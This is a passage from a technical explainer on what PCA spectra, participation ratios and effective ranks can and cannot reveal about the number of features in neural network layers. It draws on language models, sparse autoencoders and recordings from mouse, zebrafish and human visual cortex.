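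*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from the single assumption that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. The matrix of normalised co-occurrences then stays the same when all the months are shifted by the same amount. Its eigenvectors are cosine and sine waves over the year, and the two waves of each frequency share an eigenvalue. The slowest pair has the largest eigenvalue and forms the circle. If the association between months falls by a factor of e over six months, that pair accounts for about 60% of the variance among the months' vectors. Faster waves add smaller ripples, which Karkada and colleagues also found in word embeddings and language models.

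The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal and also carry information about the time of year. The large eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, as the eigenvalue of a correlated group grows with g, so deleting the 144 month-month entries barely changes them.

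These are eigenvalues of a table of co-occurrences, and the activation spectrum may look quite different. Suppose 1,000 features in the example layer follow the seasons so strongly that each is inactive in the opposite season. Because each is active on only 0.1% of inputs, the correlations are tiny, and the two seasonal eigenvalues of Σ_f are only 1.25. If the features have random directions, these eigenvalues don't show in the activation spectrum. It would take 40,000 such features to reach the threshold for showing.

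The result changes if the directions also reflect the season. Suppose each seasonal feature has a component of length 0.2 in one shared plane, at the angle of its season. Two features of the same season then overlap by only about 0.04 more than chance, which is close to the typical random overlap of 0.03. Yet the layer's spectrum has two outliers at about 129. Most of their height comes from the arrangement of the directions, since they would be at about 125 with the same directions and no correlations. Such a pair of outliers is better evidence of an organised code than of strongly correlated features.

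Circles can appear without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with inputs chosen so that no numbers were correlated, and its embeddings still contained circles. The network represented the sine and cosine of an angle because the calculation required them. Apollo Research's argument therefore still partly holds, since some arrangements come from what the network computes rather than from which features occur together.

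### Features with fewer causes than dimensions

A layer's spectrum can have few nonzero eigenvalues even if its feature directions span every dimension. The rank of C cannot exceed the rank of Σ_f, so if the values of 100,000 features were all linear combinations of 50 underlying variables, C would have at most 50 nonzero eigenvalues. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, at least 950 principal components would then have zero variance.

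Sparse features are rarely exactly low rank, because each usually varies somewhat on its own. In the mixture of shared and private parts, the private parts vanish only when ρ is 1. In a more realistic layer, the shared variables produce a few large eigenvalues, and the private parts produce a bulk below them. The number of outliers equals the number of shared variables strong enough to pass the threshold, and the bulk contains the differences between individual features.

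Text data behave in this approximate way. When Prieto and colleagues used longer blocks of text, the average number of different words per sample rose, but the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell. Longer blocks contain more words on the same subject, so differences in subject account for more of the variance between blocks.

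## Why the covariance does not fix the number of features

Layers with very different numbers of features can have exactly the same covariance matrix. The examples so far started with known features and derived the spectrum from them. Someone who has only a layer's activations must work in the opposite direction. Several of the earlier formulas contain the number of features, n, but the covariance alone is not enough to solve them for it.

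### One covariance, any number of features

PCA depends on the activations only through their covariance C. Two layers with the same C therefore have the same principal components and eigenvalues, and the same value for any summary of the spectrum, such as the participation ratio. If layers with many different numbers of features n can have the same C, no calculation on the spectrum can recover n.

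Any covariance matrix can come from d perpendicular features. With u_k for the eigenvectors and λ_k for the eigenvalues,

C = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + … + λ_d u_d u_dᵀ

This is also the formula for the covariance of d uncorrelated features with directions u_k and variances λ_k. These features can be as sparse as we like. A feature that equals a with probability p and is otherwise zero has variance a²p(1 − p), so even a very rare feature can have variance λ_k if a is large enough.

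The same C can also come from n features for any n above d. Take a tight frame of n unit vectors and make them the columns of a matrix F, so that FFᵀ = (n/d) I. Let C^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix whose square is C, set W = C^(1/2)F, and give every feature the variance d/n. Then

W Σ_f Wᵀ = (d/n) C^(1/2) F Fᵀ C^(1/2) = C

This construction works for every n ≥ d because tight frames exist for all such n. The columns of W generally differ in length, but we can rescale them to unit length and multiply each feature's variance by the squared length of its original column.

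Finally, a distribution with no sparse features can also have covariance C. If g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, then x = C^(1/2)g has covariance C, but its component along any given direction with nonzero variance is nonzero on almost every input.

For example, suppose that a layer has two neurons with variances 3 and 1 and no covariance between them. All of these sources produce that matrix:

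| Source | Directions | Variances |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0° and 90° | 3 and 1 |
| Three features | 0°, 135° and 225° | 2, 1 and 1 |
| Three features | 0°, 38° and −38° | 4/3 each |
| Gaussian cloud | none | 3 and 1 along the two axes |

The set with variances 2, 1 and 1 comes from applying the recipe to an equilateral triangle. The set with equal variances illustrates a more general result. *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths* (Cahill, Fickus and colleagues, 2011) builds on a classical theorem by Schur and Horn. In the terms used here, n uncorrelated features with chosen variances can produce a chosen spectrum if and only if the variances and the eigenvalues have the same sum and, for every k, the sum of the k largest variances is no more than the sum of the k largest eigenvalues.

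Equal variances always meet these conditions, because the largest few numbers in a list never average less than the whole list. The spectrum 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 could therefore come from five features with variance 3.2, from 16 with variance 1 or from 16,000 with variance 0.001. If the features are uncorrelated, none can have a variance above 8, and no two can have variances that add up to more than 12. These limits restrict the strongest features but set no upper limit on n.

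Cahill and colleagues also showed how to construct every such set of directions. Their method adds one vector at a time. Each new vector raises the sum of the eigenvalues by its squared length, and no eigenvalue can rise above the next larger one from the previous step. The designer chooses a sequence of spectra that obeys these rules, from all zeros to the target, and then computes the vector that produces each step.

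Even for a fixed n, many different sets of features can have the same covariance. Cahill and colleagues cite a result that tight frames of n unit vectors in d dimensions form a family with (d − 1)(n − d − 1) free parameters, not counting rotations of the whole set. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 99 million parameters, and every member of the family has the same flat spectrum.

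### One set of features, any spectrum

The spectrum can also change while the features stay the same. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives the activations equal variance in every direction:

y = C^(−1/2)x

Whitening replaces x with y = C^(−1/2)x, which requires that C has no zero eigenvalues. The covariance of y is the identity matrix, so its spectrum is flat and its participation ratio is d, whatever the original spectrum was. But y still contains the same n features with the same values, now along the directions C^(−1/2)w_i. If we scale each of these directions by the standard deviation of its feature, they form a tight frame, however unevenly the original directions were arranged.

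Whitening does not make the features harder to read. If a later layer reads a feature by projecting x onto a vector r, it gets the same number by projecting y onto C^(1/2)r. We could also give the layer any spectrum we liked by multiplying y by the square root of another covariance matrix. After whitening, the covariance is the identity matrix whatever n is, so any information about n in the activations must lie in other statistics, such as fourth-order ones.

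Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give an extreme example in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors c_i and add the same long vector λa to each, so the feature directions are c_i + λa. They read the features with the vectors c_i + λb, where b is nearly perpendicular to a and to every c_i. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the vector that reads it.

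If a and b are exactly perpendicular to each other and to all the c_i, which takes two extra dimensions, the linear readouts are the same as without the added vectors. But if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, about 90% of the layer's variance now lies along a. The participation ratio is then about 1.2, even though the layer may hold 100,000 features.

### Dividing the total variance by the variance of one feature

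If the feature directions have unit length and the features are uncorrelated, the total variance of a layer is the sum of the feature variances. If all features also have the same known variance v, dividing the total by v gives the number of features, n. The example layer has a total variance of 100 and features of variance 0.001, which gives 100,000 features.

But the covariance does not contain v. If each feature takes the value 1 when active, these three layers all have a total variance of about 100:

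- 1,000 features, each active on 11.3% of inputs
- 100,000 features, each active on 0.1% of inputs
- 10 million features, each active on 0.001% of inputs

The three cases have about 113, 100 and 100 active features per input. The total variance is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many features are active at once, if their typical size is known. If active features had the value 2 instead of 1, each would contribute four times as much variance, and 25,000 features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, would give the same total.

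### Inverting the participation ratio

The participation ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the activations, so it avoids the problem of the unknown v. For features of equal variance in random directions, 1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n. Solving for n gives

n ≈ d·PR/(d − PR)

With d = 1,000 and PR = 990.1, this gives the correct number, 100,000. So in this special case, 1,000 eigenvalues are enough to count 100,000 features. But the estimate depends on the small gap between PR and d, which makes it very sensitive to errors in PR. Near 100,000 features, an error of one unit in PR, or 0.1%, changes the estimate by about 10,000. If the layer had a million features, PR would be 999, and an error of one unit could make the estimate infinite.

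The formula's estimate depends on each of its assumptions. If the directions form a tight frame, PR equals d and the estimate is infinite, even if the layer has only 1,000 features. Directions that are somewhat more evenly spread than random ones, like those of the frequent features in the autoencoders of Liu and colleagues, produce an overestimate. A shared tilt produces an underestimate. In the earlier example of 50,000 directions that each have a cosine of 0.1 with one shared direction, PR falls from 980 to about 910, and the formula gives about 10,000 features.

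If the variances are unequal, the formula gives the effective feature count n_eff instead of n. For 100,000 features where feature i has variance 1/i, PR is 82 and the formula gives 89.

Noise also distorts the result. Suppose independent noise has the same variance in every direction, equal to the average variance of the signal. This doubles the mean eigenvalue but doesn't change the spread around it, so the spectrum is half as wide relative to its mean. The formula therefore returns four times the true number of features.

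### The effect of a limited number of samples

These calculations use the true covariance, but researchers have to estimate it from N samples. Chun and colleagues worked out how this biases the participation ratio. A short derivation shows where the bias comes from. Let x_s be the activations on sample s, with the mean already subtracted. The estimated covariance matrix is the average of x_s x_sᵀ over the samples, and the sum of its squared eigenvalues is

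(1/N²) Σ_s Σ_t (x_sᵀx_t)²

Terms that pair two different samples average to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the true C, which is the quantity we want. The N terms that pair a sample with itself are much larger. Each equals ‖x_s‖⁴, the squared length of the activation vector, squared again. Dividing everything by the squared total variance gives

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR + 1/(Nψ), where ψ = (E‖x‖²)² / E‖x‖⁴

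If all activation vectors have the same length, ψ is 1. For Gaussian activations spread over many dimensions, the lengths vary so little that ψ is still close to 1. With equal feature variances and random directions, the formula becomes

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/d + 1/n + 1/N

Chun and colleagues compare this kind of sum to the law for electrical resistors in parallel. The smallest of the three numbers has the most effect on the result, and the number of features n and the number of samples N affect it in exactly the same way. With 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 features and 100,000 samples, the measured PR is about 980. The inversion formula ignores N, so it gives 50,000 features, half the true number. Its estimate can never exceed about N. With 100,000 samples, it would be about 91,000 even if the layer had a million features.

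Subtracting 1/N before inverting removes the bias if ψ is 1. Sparse features lower ψ slightly because the number of active features varies between inputs. In the example layer, with about 100 features active at a time, 1/ψ is about 1.012, so correcting for ψ changes the estimated n by about 1%.

The correction matters much more if the activations have very unequal lengths. Suppose 1% of inputs produce activation vectors ten times as long as the rest but otherwise similar. The squared lengths are then 100 for 1% of the inputs and 1 for the others, which makes ψ about 0.04, so the 100,000 samples count as only about 3,900. The measured PR falls to about 790. Subtracting 1/N no longer helps much, and the estimate comes out at about 3,900 features instead of 100,000.

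Chun and colleagues describe ψ as the effective fraction of inputs that evoke a large response. They derive a matching correction for neurons, because a few neurons with unusually large variance affect the 1/d term in a similar way.

Their own estimator of the participation ratio avoids the bias by averaging only over products of different samples. It can also exclude products of a neuron with itself, which removes the 1/d term and gives an estimate of the participation ratio for an unlimited number of neurons. When the directions are random, that value is n_eff, so the estimator does the inversion and corrects for sampling in one step.

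Chun and colleagues tested this on artificial neurons that each responded to a random mixture of 50 Gaussian variables, plus noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of neuron and sample counts, while the uncorrected estimate kept changing. This confirms that the inversion works when its assumptions hold.

The setting suits brain recordings, where the recorded neurons are a sample from a much larger population. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron in the layer, and Chun and colleagues regard the correction for neurons as unnecessary there. The uncorrected estimate cannot exceed d. Correcting it gives a count of features only if the neurons' weights look like independent random draws, and the corrected estimate still equals n_eff.

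### Steps and outliers

A step in the spectrum, like those in the toy models of Ivanov and colleagues, reflects how densely groups of features share dimensions. Calculating the number of features from a step requires knowing how much variance one feature contributes, which is also the missing quantity when calculating it from the total variance. An outlier eigenvalue doesn't determine the number either, because a few strongly correlated features can produce the same outlier as thousands of weakly correlated ones.

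### Flat spectra without superposition

The table compares nine layers of 1,000 neurons. The eigenvalues are calculated for unlimited samples and shown relative to their mean. The last column gives d·PR/(d − PR).

| Contents of the layer | Features | Spectrum | PR | Estimated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular features, equal variances | 1,000 | Flat | 1,000 | Infinite |
| Tight frame, equal variances | 100,000 | Flat | 1,000 | Infinite |
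| Gaussian noise, equal in all directions | 0 | Flat | 1,000 | Infinite |
| Random directions, equal variances | 100,000 | Band from 0.81 to 1.21 | 990 | 100,000 |
| Random directions, one group of 41 with correlation 0.5 | 100,000 | Band from 0.81 to 1.21, outlier at 1.26 | 990 | 99,600 |
| Random directions, 2,500 groups of 40 with correlation 0.5 | 100,000 | Band from 0.54 to 1.86 | 903 | 9,300 |
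| Perpendicular features, variances 1/i | 1,000 | Power law | 34 | 35 |
| Random directions, variances 1/i | 100,000 | Smooth decay | 82 | 89 |
| Gaussian noise with the same covariance as 100,000 features with variances 1/i | 0 | Smooth decay | 82 | 89 |

A spectrum can look ordinary when features are in superposition, and a flat spectrum does not show that they are. The table shows that a flat spectrum can come from 100,000 overlapping features of equal variance, from 1,000 features that each have their own dimension, or from pure noise. A flat spectrum means only that the variance is spread evenly over all 1,000 dimensions, and 1,000 sources are enough to do that.

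A steep spectrum is not evidence against superposition, because a layer with 100 features per dimension can have a steep spectrum if its feature frequencies are as uneven as word frequencies.

### The rank limit on eigenvalue counts

Bereska and colleagues were counting features with a sparse autoencoder, but large autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several units. Units that always activate together are probably fragments of one feature, so the researchers tried to find them from the eigenvalues of the units' co-occurrence matrix. They concluded that this could not work. A covariance matrix that comes from d neurons has rank at most d, so its eigenvalues could not reveal more than d features, however many units the autoencoder had. Their measure uses the sizes of the units' activations instead.

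The rank argument is correct for the activations and for any linear function of them. But the autoencoder's units are not linear, because each applies a ReLU. Suppose a single neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The units are never active together, and their 2 by 2 covariance matrix has rank 2, although both depend on one neuron. The co-occurrence matrix of an autoencoder's units can therefore have a rank above d, so the argument does not rule out the analysis that Bereska and colleagues first had in mind.

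Even for the activations, the rank limit alone does not show that the number of features, n, is unidentifiable. It limits how many eigenvalues are nonzero, but their spread can still depend on n, as it does when features have random directions and equal variances. The eigenvalues do not determine n in general because layers with different numbers of features can have exactly the same eigenvalues.

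A participation ratio can exceed d if it describes the features themselves. Guo and colleagues computed one from the lengths of the feature directions in their toy model. It ranges from 1 to n and equals the number of represented features when these all have the same length and the rest have length zero. Computing it requires the matrix W, which they had because they defined the features.

Methods that decompose the activations directly can also leave the researcher to choose the number of features. Hänni and colleagues describe a study of the chess program AlphaZero that split 256-dimensional activations into 36 non-negative factors, a number the researchers chose after trying a range of values.

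### How many features could fit

Theorems about capacity relate the number of features to the number of neurons, but they don't determine how many features a given set of neurons represents. Garg and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for the linear code x = Wf. They distinguish representing features linearly, as this formula does, from being able to read them linearly, which means that one projection per feature recovers its value to within an error ε. They require this accuracy for every combination of k active features with values between −1 and 1.

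Under this strict requirement, a width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. A non-linear decoder that looks for the sparsest explanation needs only about k log(n/k). With 100,000 features, ten of them active, these expressions give about 1,150, 400 and 92 neurons respectively, up to constants that depend on ε for the linear bounds. Garg and colleagues also showed that the lower bound still applies if the features are binary and each readout only has to classify them correctly, so adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not help much.

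The proof that on the order of k² log n neurons are enough uses random directions whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features cannot produce interference above ε. For 1,000 neurons and ε = 0.5, the proof guarantees room for about six million features when at most two are active at a time, but only about 1,000 when three are, which is about as many as perpendicular directions would allow. The guarantee shrinks this fast because it covers the worst combination of features. Allowing occasional errors permits many more active features.

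These results limit how many features a layer could store but don't show how many it does store. A layer of 1,000 neurons satisfies the theorems whether it has 1,000 perpendicular features or six million features. The theorems also assume values for k and ε, and the covariance contains neither. Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by the number of features per dimension that a decoder can recover, and they note that this depends on the type of decoder, the distribution of the feature values and the permitted error.

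If k and ε are known, the covariance and the capacity theorems together give a range for the number of features n. If all 1,000 eigenvalues are above zero and there is no noise, the layer has at least 1,000 features. The theorems' lower bound on width implies an upper bound on n that grows exponentially with d, roughly as exp(C·d(log k)/k²) for some constant C. When few features are active at a time, the two bounds on n can be many orders of magnitude apart.

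## Spectra measured in trained networks and in the cortex

Most spectra measured in language models, image models, fish, mice and people decay smoothly, often roughly as a power of rank. Feature frequencies and correlations between features can both produce that shape, and some researchers instead attribute it to redundancy or to the smoothness of the code.

### Attention outputs in language models

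A transformer, the standard design for a language model, carries one activation vector per token, called the residual stream, through its layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and a feed-forward block adds the result of processing each token separately. Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors each from the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 4,096 dimensions. They ran the model on a mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers. They then subtracted the mean, left out rare vectors of extreme length and computed effective ranks from the singular values.

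The attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimensions, compared with about 90% for the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The researchers also replaced the middle layer's activations with their projection onto the strongest components and measured how well the model still predicted text. Keeping 39% of the attention output's components was enough to recover 99% of the performance lost by setting the whole output to zero. The feed-forward output needed 95% of its components and the residual stream 97%.

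Wang and colleagues trace much of the difference to the matrix that each attention block applies to the combined outputs of its parts, called heads, before adding them to the residual stream. This matrix shrinks some directions far more than others. But the residual stream sometimes has the lower effective rank. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, another open model, its effective rank was 990, compared with 1,122 for the attention output. Effective rank also varied with the text. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream's was 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code.

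The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and counted the units that never fired over 10 million tokens. The table gives results for SAEs with 32,768 units, 64 of them active at a time.

| Activations | Effective rank | Share of 4,096 dimensions | SAE units that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 57% | 76% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 89% | 0.06% |
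| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 61% | 55% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 88% | 8% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 65% | 57% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 89% | 0.09% |

An SAE usually starts with random directions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the attention output hardly varies along many of them. When they instead chose starting directions within the span of the 768 strongest principal components of the layer 15 attention output, the number of dead units in a similar SAE fell from about 16,100 to 4. They leave the exact cause of the dead units open.

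The number of live units depends on the SAE, so dead units do not necessarily mean that attention outputs contain fewer features. For the attention output of layer 15, SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 units had about 9,600, 14,900 and 21,300 live units. The effective rank was 2,506 in all three cases because it is computed from the activations alone.

The 60% figure needs care even as a measure of linear dimensionality, because it is computed from singular values, which make a spectrum look flatter than eigenvalues do. If the 4,096 eigenvalues followed an exact power law, an effective rank of 3,634 would correspond to an exponent of about 0.74 and a participation ratio of about 340. An effective rank of 2,506 would correspond to an exponent of about 1.23 and a participation ratio of about 14. The real spectra are not exact power laws, but an attention output could still fill 60% of its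 space by effective rank and 0.3% by participation ratio.

### Wider feed-forward layers mostly gain weak components

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) studies the feed-forward blocks, each of which expands its input into a wider hidden layer and then compresses it again. Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, using eight hidden-layer widths from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. For each layer, they computed the covariance of the hidden activations and used its eigenvalues to calculate the participation ratio and entropy-based effective rank.

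The effective rank grew almost in proportion to the width, with fitted exponents of 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87 for the three model sizes. The participation ratio grew more slowly and irregularly, with exponents of about 0.4 to 0.6. In the 130-million-parameter model, it was 14 at a width of 768, 25 at 3,072 and 53 at 6,144. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mainly adds directions with little variance. The evidence for the slow growth of the participation ratio is weaker than the averages suggest, because the exponent for the smallest model is 0.45 ± 0.78, which is compatible with anything from no growth to growth in proportion to the width.

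Unequal feature variances would explain why adding neurons raises the effective rank but barely changes the participation ratio (PR). With random feature directions, 1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n_eff, where d is the width and n_eff is the effective feature count, so PR stays close to n_eff once d is much larger than n_eff. The weak features spread over more dimensions as neurons are added, which raises the effective rank.

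Besides these power laws relating dimensionality to width, Jha and Reagen report that the eigenvalues themselves fall with an exponent of about 1.1 to 1.3 in LLaMA models. However, a single power law does not fit both the participation ratio and the effective rank they measured. At a width of 3,072, a participation ratio of 25 would require an exponent of about 1.1, which would give an effective rank of about 190. The measured effective rank was 582, so the spectrum has more variance in its tail than a power law with the same head.

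A layer that represents thousands of features can have a participation ratio of 25, because many overlapping features of unequal variance can produce a few strong principal components and many weak ones of similar variance.

Some spectra are steep because training has failed. When Jha and Reagen moved a normalisation step to after each block in the largest model, widening the hidden layer concentrated almost all the variance in one or two directions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27 to more than 1,400. The same model with normalised weights avoided this concentration and reached a perplexity of about 24. Perplexity is needed to identify the failure, because a shared tilt in the feature directions can also concentrate the variance without harming the readouts.

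### Steep spectra as redundant codes

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, interpret the slope of the spectrum as a measure of redundancy. A redundant code spreads the same information over several neurons, so that a later layer can recover it if some of them fail. They expect the eigenvalues to fall steeply for a redundant code, which uses only a small part of the space of possible activations, and slowly for a code without redundancy, which uses the whole space.

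Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the neurons in each layer, encourages networks to be redundant. If each of ten layers loses 20% of its neurons, a code without redundancy keeps about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its capacity by the end, while a code that corrects the errors at every layer can keep 80%.

Marshall and Kirchner tested this on an autoencoder trained on small photographs. They fitted a power law to components 10 to 50 of each layer. Without dropout, the exponent was slightly above 1 in the early layers, below 1 in the middle and above 1 again at the end. More dropout generally made the spectrum steeper, and at a rate of 20% the exponent was already close to 1. In later layers the spectra became more step-like, especially with more dropout. This is roughly what they expect from a linear error-correcting code, in which some components carry variance and the rest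 carry none. Random projections of the activations also explained more of the variance in the input when the dropout rate was higher.

The experiment is good evidence that dropout steepens spectra, because the researchers varied the dropout rate themselves. It is weaker evidence that a steep spectrum indicates redundancy. Two independent neurons with variances of 100 and 1 have a steep spectrum, but neither can replace the other.

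A redundant code can also have a flat spectrum. Let two neurons take the values +1 and −1 independently, with equal probability, and let a third neuron equal their product. Every pair of neurons is uncorrelated and all three have variance 1, so all three eigenvalues are 1. Yet the value of any one neuron can be computed from the other two. PCA does not detect this redundancy because the relation between the neurons is not linear.

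Feature frequencies could also explain the slope. A layer that stores each feature only once has a power-law spectrum if some features are much more common than others. Dropout might also steepen the spectrum by causing a network to leave out rare features, whose small contributions are hard to protect from the extra noise. Marshall and Kirchner varied the dropout rate but not the feature frequencies, so their experiment cannot separate these effects.

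In the language model GPT-2 XL, Marshall and Kirchner found exponents below 1 at every depth, which they treat as a sign of little redundancy. But the earlier example of 100,000 features with variances 1/i also has an exponent of about 0.8 between ranks 10 and 100. Jha and Reagen report exponents above 1 for LLaMA models. Because they studied different models and characterised the whole spectrum, we cannot tell from the two results whether one family of models has a more redundant code.

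### The 1/n law in mouse visual cortex

The best-known spectrum from a brain comes from the primary visual cortex of mice, the first cortical area that processes images. In 2019, neuroscientists reported that the variance of the nth principal component of this area's responses fell roughly as 1/n. They recorded about 10,000 neurons while a mouse saw 2,800 natural images, each shown twice.

The team showed each image twice to remove noise, since a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. They used cross-validated PCA, which finds the components from one set of responses, projects both sets onto them and averages the product of the two projections over all images. Noise that is independent between the showings averages to zero, leaving the variance that the images cause. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the recorded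 dimensionality also depends on the images, with about 30 linear dimensions for 32 images and about 1,000 for 2,800.

An exact 1/n spectrum over 10,000 components has a participation ratio of 58, but it takes about 3,800 components to reach 90% of the variance.

Natural images have a power-law spectrum, but the 1/n decay in the cortex persisted when the team removed that structure from the images, so it was not simply inherited from them. They proposed that the exponent reflects a compromise between efficiency and smoothness. An efficient code spreads its variance over many dimensions, which favours a flat spectrum. A smooth code gives similar responses to similar images, which requires the variance to fall fast enough.

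In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information in an optimal fashion*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) use a simple model to show where the limit comes from. The stimulus is a single angle, such as the orientation of a bar, and the components of the response are waves. Waves of frequency m have variance m^−α and amplitude m^(−α/2). A wave's slope is proportional to its amplitude times its frequency, so its squared slope is proportional to m^(2−α). The sum of the squared slopes over all frequencies is finite only if α is greater than 3. Otherwise, a tiny change in the angle can produce a disproportionately large change in the response.

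If the stimulus has D independent variables, many waves share each frequency, and the frequency of the kth component grows only as k^(1/D). The squared slopes are then proportional to k^(2/D − α), which has a finite sum only if

α > 1 + 2/D

Natural images vary in so many ways that 2/D is close to zero, so the limit is close to 1. The theory also predicts steeper spectra for simpler stimuli, and the team confirmed this with sets of images that varied in fewer ways. This result supports the theory more strongly than the single value of 1 does, because feature frequencies alone would not predict how the exponent changes with D.

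The condition applies to an infinite number of components, whereas any finite sum of slopes is finite. Researchers therefore can't show directly from a recording that a code is smooth, and have to extrapolate from the components they can measure. The condition also applies only to the covariance, so it doesn't restrict the number of features.

Tatsukawa and Teramae question whether smoothness explains why the exponent is so close to the limit. They calculated the Fisher information of the code, which bounds how precisely an unbiased decoder can estimate the stimulus. When the exponent is above the limit, the information falls as the spectrum gets steeper. When it is below the limit, the code is no longer smooth, but the information stays constant at the highest level that noise in the stimulus allows. The extra variance is in the high-frequency components, and a decoder can still rely on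 the low-frequency ones.

By this measure, any exponent up to the critical one is equally good. But slower decay requires more total activity, which uses more energy. When Tatsukawa and Teramae subtracted a small penalty for energy use from the information, the critical exponent became the optimum. The smoothness and energy explanations therefore predict the same exponent, and the measured slope alone cannot distinguish them.

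### A broken power law

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argue that the spectrum of mouse visual cortex is not a single power law. Cross-validated PCA measures the variance that images cause along components that also reflect noise. Unless the noise has the same components as the responses to images, the measured components are wrong, and so are the variances along them. The method also cannot return more eigenvalues than there are images.

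Their alternative estimates the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue and higher such averages directly from the data, without finding components, using estimators that are unbiased whatever the noise. It then searches for the spectrum that best matches these averages. To compare the methods, they simulated data with the signal and noise statistics of the seven original recordings, but gave the signal an exact power-law spectrum. Cross-validated PCA consistently underestimated the exponent, while the new method recovered it.

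A broken power law fit the real recordings best, with a shallow slope for the largest eigenvalues and a steeper one for the rest. The exponent of the steeper part was about 1.2, so the code is not at the limit of smoothness. About ten components account for roughly 30% of the variance that images cause.

Over 10,000 components, a spectrum with an exponent of 0.5 for the first ten and 1.2 for the rest puts 30% of the variance in the first ten. A pure 1/n spectrum would do the same, so the two differ mainly in the later components. The first hundred components would hold about 64% of the variance under the two-exponent spectrum and 53% under the 1/n spectrum.

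Pospisil and Pillow conclude that the responses are lower-dimensional than the 1/n law implies, but this depends on the measure. Their conclusion holds for the tail of the spectrum, whereas the participation ratio in this example rises from 58 to about 78 because the first few components are more nearly equal.

They also write that about ten features dominate the code. These "features" are principal components, and each can mix many features in the sense used here. Some resembled familiar tuning to orientation and spatial frequency, and were more reliable than the most reliable single neurons. Others were equally robust, but classic models of visual cortex did not explain them.

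A tail exponent of 1.2 could come directly from the feature variances, since a code with random directions preserves exponents above 1. The tail doesn't help much in counting those features. If the variances fall as i^−1.2 in a population of 10,000 neurons, the strong features would extend to about rank 2,000, and a floor of weaker features would dominate only beyond that rank. The experiment used 2,800 images, which leaves little room to see the floor.

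### Monkeys, fish and people

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque visual cortex, but its data cover only 166 neurons, and the paper states that larger recordings are needed.

Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, recorded brain activity in young zebrafish that were hunting or behaving spontaneously. Each recording covered about 2,000 small regions, which the researchers treated as neurons. The spectrum approximately followed a power law. It kept nearly the same shape when they analysed a random subset of the neurons and plotted rank as a fraction of the sample size. The participation ratio grew with the number of neurons and then levelled off.

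Their explanation is based on correlations between neurons and does not involve features. They place each neuron at a point in an abstract space where neurons with similar activity are close together, and let the correlation between two neurons fall slowly with distance. If the correlation falls as distance to the power −μ, the exponent of the largest eigenvalues is 1 − μ/d, where d is the dimension of the space. Differences in variance between neurons help keep the spectrum stable when the sample shrinks.

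Features in random directions would also make the participation ratio level off, at n_eff. But when Wang, Mai and colleagues kept the measured eigenvalues and replaced the eigenvectors with random ones, the spectra of smaller samples no longer matched. A code with purely random feature directions would have random eigenvectors, so the zebrafish data suggest a more organised arrangement. This evidence comes from how the covariance is spread over the neurons, which the full spectrum does not show.

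Applying PCA to recordings of ongoing activity requires choosing the length of the time step, a choice that experiments with brief images mostly avoid. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, applied PCA to 95 neurons of a sea slug and found that longer time steps lowered the number of components needed to explain the activity. Longer steps blur the timing of individual spikes and make neurons look more correlated. The same neurons can therefore have different linear dimensionalities at different time scales.

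The broadest measurements come from people. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used brain scans from volunteers who each saw about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes several times. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, here 1.8 millimetres across, each containing a very large number of neurons. Gauthaman and colleagues found the components using one set of images and measured the shared variance on held-out images. They also averaged neighbouring components in increasingly wide bins to reveal variance too weak to show in any single component.

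Gauthaman and colleagues found that the variance in volunteers' brain responses to images followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, with an exponent of about 1.6. When they shuffled the image labels, the signal disappeared. After they aligned the brains of different volunteers, many of the same dimensions appeared in each. They conclude that the dimensionality of the representation has no natural upper limit, and that published estimates mostly reflect the size of the data set.

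An exponent of 1.6 nevertheless gives a low participation ratio. With infinitely many components, the ratio would be about 4.5, and the first 27 components would hold 90% of the variance, even though thousands of dimensions can carry reliable signals.

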